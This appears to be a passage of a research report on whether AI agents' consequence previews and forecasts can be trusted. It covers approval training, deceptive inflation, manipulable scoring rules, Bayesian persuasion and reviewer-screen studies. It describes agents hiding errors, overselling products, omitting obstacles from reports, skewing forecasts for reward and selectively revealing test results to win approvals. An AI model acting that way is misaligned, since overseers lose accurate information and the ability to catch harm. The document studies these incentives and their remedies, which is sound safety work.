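The small model simulated outcomes less accurately than the large one, but most of the benefit remained. However, the outcomes were easy to simulate because they depended mostly on whether a product had a certain feature, which the table already listed.

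Another gap in the argument is that training can steer the AI towards advice that the simulator wrongly favours, even if the AI cannot change the simulator's mistakes. In the television example, the true chance of 8K is 30%. If the simulator estimates 45%, the false assurance scores 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.1 and the admission still scores 0, so training still favours honesty. If the simulator estimates 60%, the false assurance scores 0.2, and training rewards it again. Random errors will partly cancel out over many products, but a simulator that is consistently too optimistic will teach the chatbot to oversell. A planner that searches for the best predicted outcome has the same weakness.

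If ratings also train the simulator, the protection disappears. Let $q$ be the probability that the simulator assigns to the television being 8K. The false assurance then earns $2q - 1$, which rises with $q$, so training pushes $q$ towards 1. Eventually every simulated television is 8K and every simulated customer is satisfied. The rater is then judging a simulated outcome that training has shaped in the same way as the assurance.

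This could happen even if no one decides to reward the simulation. If one set of weights produces both the advice and the simulated outcome, training the adviser also changes the simulator. And if the simulator's prompt includes the conversation, the simulator may treat the false assurance as a fact about the television. A developer could guard against both problems by using a frozen copy of the model from before the training as the simulator, and by giving it only the product facts and the customer's decision.

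A consequence preview is an outcome that the agent simulates for its own overseer. If developers train the agent on approvals of its previews, they reward the simulation directly. They could instead have a separate, frozen model simulate the quarter after the cleanup for raters. This would remove the reward for misleading raters, but a frozen model without the access log would still miss the quarterly script.

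### Rating behaviour before it happens

Researchers had raters judge simulated behaviour well before RLHS. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, wanted an agent to learn what counts as unsafe without doing anything unsafe in the process. Their method, ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization), works as follows:

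1. Record an agent moving about its environment, with no person involved, and train a world model on the recordings. In the experiments, the agent moved at random.
2. Use the world model to invent sequences of behaviour that would be informative to rate.
3. Ask a person to label each step of a sequence as good, neutral or unsafe.
4. Train a group of reward models on the labels, then invent new sequences and repeat until the person is satisfied with the rewards.
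5. Deploy an agent that plans with the world model and chooses the actions with the highest predicted reward.

ReQueST searches for four kinds of sequence: those on which the reward models disagree, those they rate highest, those they rate lowest, and those least like anything the person has already rated. The highest-rated sequences help catch reward hacking, in which an agent scores well by doing something its developers didn't want. A reward model for drive cleanups might learn to reward free space above everything else. ReQueST would then generate a cleanup that empties the drive, and a person could label it unsafe before any agent tried it.

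The most informative sequences tend to be unusual. Reddy and colleagues illustrate this with the trolley problem, in which a person can divert a train from a track with several people to a track with fewer. Someone who counts lives would divert it, and someone who refuses to cause a death would not. The two agree whenever one track is empty, so a rater reveals which view they hold only by judging the rarer case, in which there are people on both tracks and more of them in the train's path.

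But a sequence can also be so unusual that it teaches nothing. ReQueST balances the two by choosing the sequence $\tau$ that maximises

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

where $J$ is how informative the sequence should be, $p$ is how likely the world model considers it, and $\lambda$ sets how much realism counts. Compare an ordinary sequence, with $J = 0.2$ and a probability of 1 in 10, with a strange one, with $J = 0.9$ and a probability of 1 in 10,000. ReQueST picks the strange one if $\lambda$ is below about 0.1. With $\lambda$ at zero, it may show people scenes that they can't make sense of and that the agent will never meet. With a very large $\lambda$, it shows them everyday scenes whose ratings it could have guessed.

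In a simple navigation task, the reward models learned to recognise every unsafe state, and the deployed agent never entered one. Agents trained with earlier methods failed 75% of the time. These tests used programs in place of human raters. A 2022 follow-up, *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, used data from human contractors to train an agent to collect objects in a first-person 3D world. The agent behaved unsafely about a tenth as often as one trained by standard reinforcement learning.

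ReQueST trains its world model only on recordings, so the ratings don't affect it. However, a search for extreme sequences will tend to find places where the world model is wrong, which is another reason to give realism some weight. Raters also have to recognise danger. They can do so when a simulated car leaves the track, but a simulation of the shared drive would show old files disappearing, which wouldn't look unsafe.

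### When raters see only part of what happened

Simulated outcomes can also mislead by leaving something out. Liang and colleagues report a case in which a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks and preferred to pay as little as possible. Two dishwashers had such racks, at $950 and $770. A chatbot trained with simulated outcomes told the customer that only the $950 one did, and the customer bought it. During training, raters had seen whether the chosen product met the requirement, but nothing about the other products. A rater would have seen that the dishwasher was suitable, but not that the customer had paid $180 more than necessary.

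*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses mathematically what RLHF teaches when raters see only part of what happened. In one example, an agent installs software and the rater reads the log. The agent can add a short instruction to its command that hides error messages. If the log contains nothing about the installation, the rater can't tell whether the agent never tried to install the software or failed and hid the error.

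Suppose, for illustration, that the installation works 60% of the time. Success is worth 10, not trying 0, a visible failure −10, and a hidden failure −15, because the user takes longer to discover it. A rater who sees an empty log thinks there is a 20% chance that it hides a failure, so they value it at 0.2 × (−15) = −3.

| What the agent does | True average value | Average value as it looks to the rater |
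|---|---|---|
| Tries, with errors visible | 2 | 2 |
| Tries, with errors hidden | 0 | 4.8 |
| Doesn't try | 0 | −3 |

Training on this rater's choices teaches the agent to hide errors. Lang and colleagues call the result deceptive inflation. An agent's behaviour meets their definition if the rater overestimates its results by more, on average, than those of the truly best behaviour, and its results also look better to the rater. In the example, the average overestimate rises from 0 to 4.8, and the apparent value from 2 to 4.8. The definition doesn't include the agent's intent.

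A more suspicious rater would remove the incentive to hide errors, but only if they thought an empty log had more than a two-thirds chance of hiding a failure. Too much suspicion creates a different problem. Suppose the installation works only 10% of the time, so that the agent would do best not to try, and the rater is 90% sure that an empty log hides a failure. The rater then values an empty log at −13.5 and correctly values an open attempt at −8 on average. Training teaches the agent to attempt an installation that will probably fail, just to show that it isn't hiding anything. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, meaning that the agent gives up real value to stop the rater from underestimating it. They compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, which leaves no time to plan the next steps.

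Lang and colleagues prove that if what happened fully determines what the rater sees, and the behaviour that earns the best ratings isn't the best behaviour, then an agent whose training fully maximises its ratings must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. As an exception, they describe a rater who knows exactly how the agent behaves and reasons perfectly. This rater would give accurate feedback even without looking at the log, because they could work out the average result. No overseer knows an agent that well, but one who knew how often its clean previews had hidden a harm would come closer.

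Their theory leaves out AI systems that describe their own results, such as one that manages a person's savings and tells them the balance is growing. A preview is this kind of description. The installing agent has to run a particular command to keep an error out of the log, whereas an agent writing a preview can write "no active project affected" whatever it has found. Training on approvals would presumably shape previews at least as easily as it shapes logs.

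### Working out what the rater believed

If developers knew what behaviour raters thought they saw, they could credit the rating to that behaviour. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) develops this proposal. It uses a 2017 example in which people rated videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Some raters approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because on video the hand seemed to be holding it. Standard training would reward the hand for being in front of the ball. A developer who knew the raters thought they had seen a grasp would conclude that they liked grasping, and reward that instead.

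Lang and colleagues had already tried a version of this on four toy cases, using simulated raters whose beliefs they knew exactly. Standard training found the best behaviour in none of them, while training that took the raters' beliefs into account found it in three. They attributed one of these successes to luck, because the ratings didn't contain enough information to determine what the rater wanted.

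That kind of ambiguity can remain even when developers know the raters' beliefs perfectly. Lang and Forré treat a belief as a list of features, each present to some degree, and a rating as the sum

$$\text{rating} = \sum_i \epsilon_i r_i$$

where $\epsilon_i$ is how strongly the rater believes feature $i$ is present and $r_i$ is how much they value it. Suppose raters care about two features of a cleanup, that it frees space and that it spares active projects. If they believe that every cleanup they see does both, their ratings reveal only the total, $r_1 + r_2$. A total of 10 could mean 9 for the space and 1 for the projects, or the reverse. A cleanup that frees space and wrecks a project would then deserve either 9 or 1, and the ratings can't show which. A single cleanup that raters believed had harmed a project would settle it.

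Reassuring previews make this problem worse. If every preview convinces raters that no project will suffer, their ratings never reveal how much they would mind if one did. ReQueST's unusual sequences could help by showing raters cases that ordinary previews never describe.

Nobody can list everything a rater believes, so Lang and Forré suggest building the model of raters' beliefs from the internal features of existing AI models. Their work is theoretical, and they leave experiments to others. Developers who used the method would have to trust one AI system's account of what raters believed about another, and that account would need to be independent of the ratings.

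### Evidence from newer models

The most direct evidence that approval training makes a system oversell comes from Llama-2-7B (2023) and Llama-3-8B (2024), which are small and old by the standards of 2026. A more capable chatbot might make fewer false claims about televisions because it reads the product table more carefully, but it might also be better at finding claims that customers don't question. Lang and Forré cite experiments in which language models led people with limited time or skill to overrate the models' answers and programs, but those experiments also date from 2024.

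A finding from November 2026 is about much stronger models, but it concerns their reports rather than their forecasts. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the safety document that OpenAI published with the two models. They performed about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* gives the example of a missing file that blocked the task. OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce these omissions.

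The finding shows that a current model may leave a problem out of a report even after running into it, and a preview gives it a similar opportunity. But the finding doesn't show that approval training is the cause, because a model could learn the same habit from automatic tests that reward finished work and give no credit for admitting a problem. The extra instructions succeeded, which suggests that the models can report the obstacles when asked. An overseer might also learn more by asking the agent what could go wrong with a cleanup, though only about problems the agent knows of.

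Approval training could also explain why models' self-forecasts flatter them, but so could other things. Researchers could test this more directly by training two copies of a current agent, one on approvals people give after reading its previews and the other on approvals they give after seeing the results. They could then compare each copy's previews with what happened. If the copy trained on previews described its cleanups more favourably without doing them better, training on approval of previews would be the likely reason.

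## Can a forecaster be rewarded for honesty when its forecast decides what happens?

A developer could score an agent's forecasts against what happened and reward it for accuracy instead of training it on approval. This works for weather forecasts, which don't change the weather. But a preview affects whether the cleanup it describes takes place, so a misleading forecast can bring the agent a higher reward than an honest one.

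### Why honesty pays when the forecast changes nothing

A proper scoring rule is a reward for forecasts that is highest on average when the forecaster reports its true belief. One minus the Brier score is such a reward. If the chance of rain is $p$ and the forecaster reports $r$, the average reward is

$$1 - p(1-r)^2 - (1-p)r^2 = 1 - p(1-p) - (r-p)^2$$

The report appears only in the last term on the right, which is zero if $r = p$ and lowers the average score otherwise. With a 70% chance of rain, reporting 0.7 scores 0.79 on average and reporting 0.9 scores 0.75. Another proper rule, the logarithmic score, is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) point out in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that developers already use this score to train large language models.

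The middle term, $p(1-p)$, measures how unpredictable the event is. It is 0.25 for a coin toss and 0.09 for an event with a 10% chance. A weather forecaster can't change this term, and the case for honesty depends on that. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) cites a 1956 paper by McCarthy that spelled out the assumption that neither the forecaster nor the person asking can influence the event. An agent whose forecast determines the overseer's choice can influence which event it will face, so it can steer towards a predictable one.

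### Talking down the better action

Suppose an agent forecasts the chance that each of two cleanups will succeed. The overseer runs the one with the higher forecast, and the developer scores only that forecast, since the other cleanup never happens. The true chances are 0.5 for cleanup A and 0.1 for cleanup B.

| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | The overseer runs | Agent's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
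| 0.5 (true) | 0.1 (true) | A | 0.75 |
| 0 (false) | 0.1 (true) | B | 0.91 |

Lying earns the agent a higher reward because B, which will probably fail, is easier to predict than A, which has an even chance of success. The lie lowers the overseer's chance of success from 50% to 10%. The agent's record still looks excellent, because its forecasts for the cleanups that took place are perfectly calibrated and nobody tests what it said about A.

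The same problem affects decision markets, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999. Traders forecast how each option would turn out, the decision maker takes the most promising one, and trades on the others are void. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company choosing between solar and wind power. The market forecast gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind a two-fifths chance. The last trader agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only one-third. If the trader reports this honestly, the company chooses wind, and the trader earns nothing because they didn't change the wind forecast. If the trader reports solar honestly but claims that wind can't make a profit, the company chooses solar, which the trader believes is the worse investment, and the trader collects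 a reward for correcting the solar forecast.

### Talking an action up to win approval

When the overseer has a single action to approve or refuse, the agent usually has an incentive to misreport its forecast. Suppose the overseer approves any cleanup with a forecast of at least 0.8, and a refused cleanup earns the agent nothing. If the true chance of success is 0.7, an honest agent is refused and earns 0. Reporting 0.8 wins approval and earns 1 − 0.21 − 0.01 = 0.78 on average. Even a cleanup with a 10% chance of success would earn 0.42 on average if the agent reported 0.8. The agent therefore has a reason to report at least 0.8 every time, so the threshold no longer screens out cleanups that are likely to fail.

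Giving the agent a flat reward whenever the overseer refuses a cleanup would fix this example. An agent that exaggerates to reach 0.8 can earn at most 0.84 on average, so if every refusal earns it 0.84, it gains nothing by exaggerating. But the agent could collect 0.84 each time by proposing hopeless cleanups. The reward also has to match the overseer's real threshold. If the overseer approves at 0.7, an agent with a 0.75 cleanup would earn only 0.81 on average by being honest, so it would do better to understate the cleanup's chance of success, get refused and collect 0.84.

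The agent may also value approval for its own sake, for example because its training rewarded approval as well as accuracy. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, proposed payments that cancel out an expert's stake in the decision. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, prove that without such payments, the approval rule that serves the overseer best always gives some agents a reason to exaggerate, unless the agent values approval too highly.

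But the exaggeration is predictable, so the overseer can correct for it by raising the approval threshold. In their example, the overseer wants to approve actions with at least a 0.4 chance of success, and approval is worth 0.09 to the agent in units of the Brier score. Reporting $r$ when the true chance is 0.4 worsens the agent's expected Brier score by $(r-0.4)^2$, which reaches 0.09 at $r = 0.7$. If the overseer sets the threshold at 0.7, agents find it worthwhile to report 0.7 or more if their chance of success is above 0.4, but not if it is below. The overseer then approves exactly the right actions, although many of the forecasts are false.

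This solution works in fewer cases when the overseer needs to be nearly sure. If the overseer wants at least 0.8, the highest possible bar is a forecast of 1, and an agent whose true figure is 0.8 loses only $0.2^2 = 0.04$ by claiming certainty. If approval is worth more than 0.04 to the agent, no fixed bar separates good cleanups from bad ones. The overseer also has to know what approval is worth to the agent, which is hard to measure in a trained model. And the analysis assumes that the agent gets a score for every report, even for refused actions, which have no outcome to score.

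### Leaving the choice partly to chance

*Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) reports that Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no score gives a forecaster a strict reason to be honest about every action if the overseer chooses without any randomness. The forecaster loses nothing by misdescribing an action that the overseer is certain not to take. Chen and Kash extended the theory to overseers who choose partly at random. If every action might be taken, the developer can restore the incentive to be honest by dividing each score by the chance that the overseer would take that action.

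Suppose the overseer runs the cleanup with the higher forecast 95% of the time and the other one 5% of the time. The developer divides the agent's score by 0.95 in the first case and by 0.05 in the second. This cancels out how likely each cleanup was to be run, so the agent earns on average what it would earn if the overseer tried both. An honest agent earns 0.75 + 0.91 = 1.66. An agent that claims A can't succeed earns 0.50 + 0.91 = 1.41, whichever cleanup the overseer then favours. Chen and colleagues compare the method to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If any question might be marked, and those less likely to be marked count for more, students can't gain by neglecting some of them.

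To get this honesty, the overseer must sometimes take the worse action. With A and B, this lowers the success rate only from 50% to 48%. With approvals, the overseer would have to let through some cleanups that the agent itself had forecast to be harmful. Suppose half of 100 refused cleanups would do harm, and the company gains 1 unit from each harmless cleanup and loses 4 from each harmful one. Approving five of the 100 at random then loses the company 7.5 units on average. Making random approvals rarer would reduce this loss, but *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) warns that small probabilities make rewards vary widely and expose the decision maker to large worst-case losses. The developer multiplies a score by 20 when the probability of approval is 5%, and by 1,000 when it is 0.1%, so training would depend on a few very large rewards.

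Random approvals would, however, give the company outcomes it otherwise lacks for the kind of cleanup it usually refuses. It could get these outcomes more safely by running refused cleanups on a copy of the drive, provided the copy includes whatever depends on the files, such as the quarterly script. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) treats the various remedies as interchangeable ways to get an outcome for scoring that doesn't depend on the forecaster's own advice.

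*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) avoids randomising by making forecasters compete. Each earns its own score minus its rival's, and the overseer takes the action that receives the best forecast from any of them. Suppose one agent claims that A can't succeed while its rival honestly reports 0.5. The overseer runs A anyway, and the liar scores 0.50 to its rival's 0.75. If the first agent instead falsely forecasts 0.9 for B, the overseer runs B, and the liar scores 0.27 to its rival's 0.91. The liar loses in both cases, so the overseer can always take the best action. But this depends on at least one rival knowing the truth. Two copies of the same agent would both miss the quarterly script, and they might learn to skew their forecasts in the same direction so that neither loses to the other.

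### Paying the agent by results

If the overseer always follows the agent's recommendation, the developer can reward results instead. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove in *Decision Scoring Rules* that any reward that keeps the recommendation honest amounts to giving or selling the agent shares in the overseer's payoff. For example, an agent that earns one unit per successful cleanup expects 0.5 units from A and 0.1 from B, so it recommends A.

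Selling the shares at a rising price also draws out a forecast, because the agent buys until the next share costs more than it expects the share to pay. For an action that either succeeds or fails, one such reward is

$$2rx - r^2$$

where $r$ is the forecast and $x$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The agent in effect buys $2r$ shares for a total price of $r^2$. On average it earns most by reporting the true chance $p$, which brings $p^2$, or 0.25 for A and 0.01 for B. Brier scoring would pay nearly 1 for a failure that the agent had confidently forecast, whereas this rule never pays for a failure.

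For approvals, the payoff must also count harm. If a harmless cleanup is worth 1, a harmful one −4 and a refusal 0, then a cleanup with a 0.7 chance of being harmless has an expected payoff of 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5, so an agent that holds a share of the payoff has a reason to prefer refusal.

This remedy limits what the developer can ask for. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that such a reward can strictly encourage honesty only about the recommendation and its expected payoff. It can't reward accuracy about particular outcomes, such as whether the finance report will fail, because the agent would start to recommend actions with predictable outcomes. In one of their examples, the best action leads to any of several outcomes with equal probability, and another action always leads to a bad outcome. With ten equally likely outcomes, their version of Brier scoring gives an honest forecast 0.1 for the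 best action and 1 for the bad one.

A developer therefore can't get detailed forecasts of consequences just by adding a bonus for accurate detail to the reward of the agent that picks the cleanup. The developer could safely give that bonus to a separate forecaster whose answers had no influence on which cleanup went ahead, but then the overseer couldn't use the forecast to decide.

The company also has to observe its own payoff. If nobody traces a failed finance report to the cleanup, the agent's shares pay out as if the cleanup had gone well.

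### Forecasts that change their own outcome

Sometimes a forecast changes the event it describes as well as the decision about it. A warning that colleagues will probably lose files may lead them to rescue the files, which makes the warning false. Researchers call such forecasts performative. Oesterheld and colleagues use the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. The higher the published figure, the more readers withdraw their money. The table applies the formula from their example and adds the average reward when the reward is one minus the Brier score.

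| Published chance of a run | Resulting chance of a run | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.919 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.910 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.760 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.910 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.946 |

Three of these forecasts are honest, meaning each matches the chance of a run once readers have seen it. Such a forecast is called a fixed point. But none of the three earns the highest score. An AI that cared only about its score would say that a run was certain, and a run would nearly always follow.

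Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under every strictly proper score, the highest-scoring forecast is sometimes dishonest, even where only one honest forecast exists and a change in the forecast changes the actual probabilities by a smaller amount. They also ran a simulation with five possible outcomes and randomly chosen effects of the forecast on them. Over 948 cases, the highest-scoring forecast was off by an average distance of 0.10, about the same as putting one outcome 7 percentage points too high and another 7 points too low.

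When there are only two outcomes and the forecast's influence is limited, a specially designed score can bring the forecast with the highest expected score as close to honest as the developer likes. However, the penalty for a given error might then be enormous at a forecast of two-thirds and trivial at one-half, so a model trained on the score could become inaccurate over much of the range. With three or more outcomes, no proper score can guarantee arbitrarily small errors. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, found a simple class of scores that removes the incentive to manipulate in a two-outcome model that includes audits.

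Changing the training may be more practical than changing the score. The developer can publish a forecast, record what happens, and then adjust the model to fit that record as if the forecast had had no influence. Under suitable conditions, repeating this process leads to an honest forecast, because it never rewards the model for steering the outcome toward something predictable, as reinforcement learning on the final score would.

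Honesty doesn't guarantee a good outcome, though. In the bank example, this kind of training settles at 10% if the first forecast is below 60%, and at 90% if it is above. Both forecasts are honest, but the 90% forecast keeps a run on the bank very likely. To avoid that, the developer would have to start training from a forecast below 60%.

### What truthful previews can hide

An agent that never says anything false can still influence the overseer by choosing what to reveal. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) measures how much the agent can gain this way. Its example is a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants to convict only the guilty. The prosecutor chooses which investigation to carry out but must report its result truthfully, and the judge knows how the investigation works.

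Suppose the prosecutor is replaced by an agent and the judge by an overseer, who approves an action if it has at least a 50% chance of being safe. If 30 of every 100 proposed actions are safe, an overseer with no other information refuses them all. The agent gets the most approvals with a check that passes every safe action and three in seven of the harmful ones, chosen at random.

| What the check reveals | Actions approved | Harmful actions among them |
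|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Exactly which actions are safe | 30 | 0 |
| What the agent would choose to reveal | 60 | 30 |

An action that passes has exactly a 50% chance of being safe, so the overseer is right to approve it. The overseer therefore approves 60% of all actions, even though it reasons correctly and knows that 70% are harmful. No policy can win more approvals from a rational overseer, because if more than 30 harmful actions passed along with the 30 safe ones, a passing action would be less than 50% likely to be safe.

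The overseer gains nothing from this preview. If a safe action is worth 1 and a harmful one −1, the 60 approvals are worth zero in total, the same as refusing everything. With full information, the overseer would gain 30. But an overseer who can credibly insist on more certainty forces the agent to reveal more. If the overseer requires an 80% chance that an action is safe, the agent's best check passes 37.5 actions in every 100, of which 7.5 are harmful, and the overseer gains 22.5. The company would have to set this bar before training the agent and stick to it, even though an action with a 60% chance of being safe would be worth approving when considered alone.

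An agent can get this result with a simple test. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) analyses a sender who can repeat a test, show a favourable result, and otherwise stay silent. Suppose a test passes every safe cleanup and wrongly passes 24% of harmful ones. Run once, it passes about 47 cleanups in 100, of which 17 are harmful. If the agent runs it twice and shows any pass it gets, about 60 appear to pass, of which 30 are harmful. Every result the agent shows is genuine, but an overseer who thinks it ran the test once will put the chance that a passed cleanup is safe at 64% when it is 50%. A record of every run, kept outside the agent's control, would show the overseer how many times the test was run.

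### When the agent can't commit

Persuasion works in the prosecutor's favour because the judge can trust that the investigation was done as described. Many advisers can offer only their word. Economists call this cheap talk, meaning statements that the speaker loses nothing by making and the listener can't directly verify. *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (2023) identifies the ability to commit as the fundamental difference between persuasion and cheap talk, and gives a broker advising an investor as a case where commitment is unrealistic.

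Without commitment, the agent in the example wins no approvals. If "safe" won approval, the agent would say it about all 100 actions, only 30 of which are safe, so a rational overseer would ignore it. The agent would like to promise to say "safe" about only three in seven harmful actions, but whenever it meets a harmful one, it does better by saying "safe". This fits the finding in *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) that commitment typically helps a sender exactly when the sender would want to randomise if it could commit.

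Commitment can also be partial. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* describes a central bank whose report follows its official policy with some probability and otherwise says whatever the country's leader wants. Suppose the agent's safety check is likewise sometimes replaced by the agent's own claim that an action is safe, and the overseer can't tell when. If this happens less than about 43% of the time, the agent can still get 60 approvals by making the official check stricter. Above that rate, too many harmful actions pass however strict the official check is, and the overseer stops approving anything.

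Cheap talk can be informative when the two sides' interests partly agree. As *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) recounts, Crawford and Sobel showed in 1982 that the speaker can then convey broad categories but not exact values. Suppose any share of a folder, from none to all, is equally likely to be unneeded. The overseer wants to delete exactly that share. The agent wants to delete 10 percentage points more, because its training rewarded freeing space. Both consider deleting too much as bad as deleting too little by the same amount. The overseer can't trust an exact figure, since the agent would inflate it. But the overseer can rely on a report of "a little" for any share below 30% and "a lot" for any share above, and responds by deleting 15% or 65%. When the unneeded share is exactly 30%, the agent wants to delete 40%, which is equally far from both. Below 30% it prefers the smaller deletion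 and above 30% the larger, so it has no reason to use the wrong statement. If the agent wanted to delete 25 points more than the overseer, the overseer could learn nothing even from vague statements.

By this reasoning, an agent's exact-sounding preview may contain no more reliable information than a rough category. The meaning of the categories may also shift. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (2026) shows that senders who learn by reinforcement can develop informative language, but that this language never stabilizes when the two sides' interests conflict. If that holds for agents trained on approval, "no active project affected" could mean something weaker after each round of training.

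### How well the assumptions fit trained systems

All of these models assume a forecaster with definite beliefs. Current language models fit this assumption poorly, because the confidence they state can change a lot with the form of the question. A language model may have no single probability for a proper score to elicit, although training on the score could help create one.

The models also assume that the forecaster picks whichever report earns the most reward. This describes the direction in which training pushes an AI better than it describes any particular AI. In the approval example, training could easily find the dishonest strategy, because an agent that reports 0.7 only has to drift up to 0.8 to start getting approvals. Talking down cleanup A takes a larger jump. Lowering the forecast for A from 0.5 to 0.3 earns the agent less reward than honesty does, and lying earns more reward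 only once that forecast falls below B's 0.1. Training that makes small changes might never get there, though an AI that reasons about how its score works could go there directly.

How much a forecast decides what happens depends on the overseer. If the overseer approves nearly everything, the agent has little reason to distort its forecasts, and ordinary scoring would work almost as well as it does for the weather. But the forecasts would then prevent almost no harm. The more the overseer acts on the forecasts, the more the developer needs one of the remedies.

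A deployed model resembles the sender in the persuasion model because it is committed to its habits of disclosure in a way that a broker is not: its weights stay the same until the next update. Training is more like cheap talk, since each reward depends on a single preview, and the model earns more reward by calling one more harmful action safe as long as raters still believe the label. Training might therefore produce an agent that calls almost everything safe, and that policy would then stay fixed during deployment.

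A rational overseer who knew the policy would ignore such an agent, but a real overseer may not know it. The maximum of 60 approvals applies only to overseers who understand how the agent selects what to show. The same agent could win all 100 approvals from an overseer who believes every "safe". *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also suggests that a language model can persuade strategically without any prior commitment. The persuader describes, within the conversation, how an honest or a dishonest speaker would behave, and the listener revises its beliefs in response. With extra training, small models became as persuasive as much larger ones.

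## Which approval screens and review procedures help people catch a bad forecast?

An agent that chooses what goes into its previews can mislead an overseer without writing anything false. A company can reduce that risk by building the approval screen from a source the agent doesn't control. Hossain and colleagues tested such a screen.

### Four screens for the same request

Eighty unpaid volunteers played the role of reviewers for an agent that handled email, documents and purchases. Each volunteer used one of four screens to make 12 decisions, and half the requests broke the user's instructions.

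The simplest screen gave a short description of the action. The second added the exact command, including the file and the recipient. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but highlighted the relevant log entries and combined them in one statement above the buttons. In the invoice example, the statement explained that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor. The statement didn't label this a violation, so reviewers had to compare it with the instruction to send only summary totals.

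| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Exact command | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| Same facts, linked in a statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the facts, and the benefit of linking them is less certain. The adjusted difference between the last two screens was 7.9 percentage points in favour of the linked statement, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points in its favour to 3.8 points against it, so linking may have had no effect. Only 20 people used each screen. When a violation depended on a chain of steps, reviewers with either screen approved 7 of 30, perhaps because one statement is too short to explain a chain that passes through several files.

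The fuller screens also led people to refuse more harmless requests, which make up nearly all requests in ordinary use. Suppose 20 requests in 1,000 are harmful and people behave as they did in the study. Replacing the short description with the linked statement would stop about 6 more harmful actions, but people would also refuse about 57 more harmless requests and spend nearly five more hours deciding. They might also become less careful, as Anthropic's testers apparently did after dozens of harmless prompts.

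### Why the statement comes from a record

The system behind the fourth screen relies on its own record of the agent's actions. When the agent writes a file, the system records every source the agent used and attaches all of their histories to the new file. It doesn't work out which contents the agent copied, so it may flag a harmless file. But the agent can't hide a sensitive source by giving the new file a harmless-sounding name. If part of the history is missing, the system reports the result as unknown instead of safe.

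An agent's own list of steps would be a poor way to check what it did. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) watched eight people supervise commercial agents. The most common error was a mismatch between the step an agent listed and what it had done. In one case, the agent listed clicking July 4, but the screen showed July 9 selected.

The volunteers in the four-screen study saw only correct statements. In a separate test by Hossain and colleagues, the monitoring system detected 107 of 120 violations, or 89%. If reviewers caught 76% of the violations it detected, as they did in the study, and none of those it missed, they would catch about 68% overall, the same as people with the full log. So with a complete record, the linked statement would probably do little harm even if reviewers stopped looking for anything else.

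An incomplete record is riskier, because the system found only 64% of the violations that spanned several steps when parts of the record were missing. Reviewers would have to catch nearly half of the violations it missed to do as well as people with the full record. Nobody has measured how many they would catch, and Hossain and colleagues say the next step is to test deliberately wrong or incomplete statements.

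A screen that states where a file came from and where it will go is easier to get right than most forecasts, because the record contains both facts. A similar screen for the shared drive could state that a script read nine of the 412 files last quarter, but the employee would still have to forecast whether anyone will need those files next quarter.

The same system can also block actions without asking anyone. With blocking on, one agent carried out 6 unsafe actions in 120 runs instead of 52, and another carried out 7 instead of 58. Each agent completed four fewer harmless jobs out of 120. Both agents ran on small models, but these reductions are larger than any the screens achieved. Hossain and colleagues suggest that the system block clear violations and send a person only the cases it marks as unknown.

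### Faster review with the same misses

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies in which people checked work that a web-browsing agent had already done, which should be easier than checking a forecast. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

In the first study, participants used the agent's standard display, a long list of steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three of those six participants noticed.

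The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. People recognised 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between designs, so these figures are only a rough guide. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A plan to find old files, keep the legal folder and delete the rest also looks reasonable, because its steps don't mention the assumption that makes it fail.

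The third study added the requirements and assumptions to the standard display and linked them to the relevant steps. People who found an error took about 230 seconds, compared with 271 with the standard display. Overall accuracy was 77%, up from 73%, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The published averages imply that people missed 11 of 24 wrong answers with either display, so the small gain came entirely from rejecting fewer correct answers.

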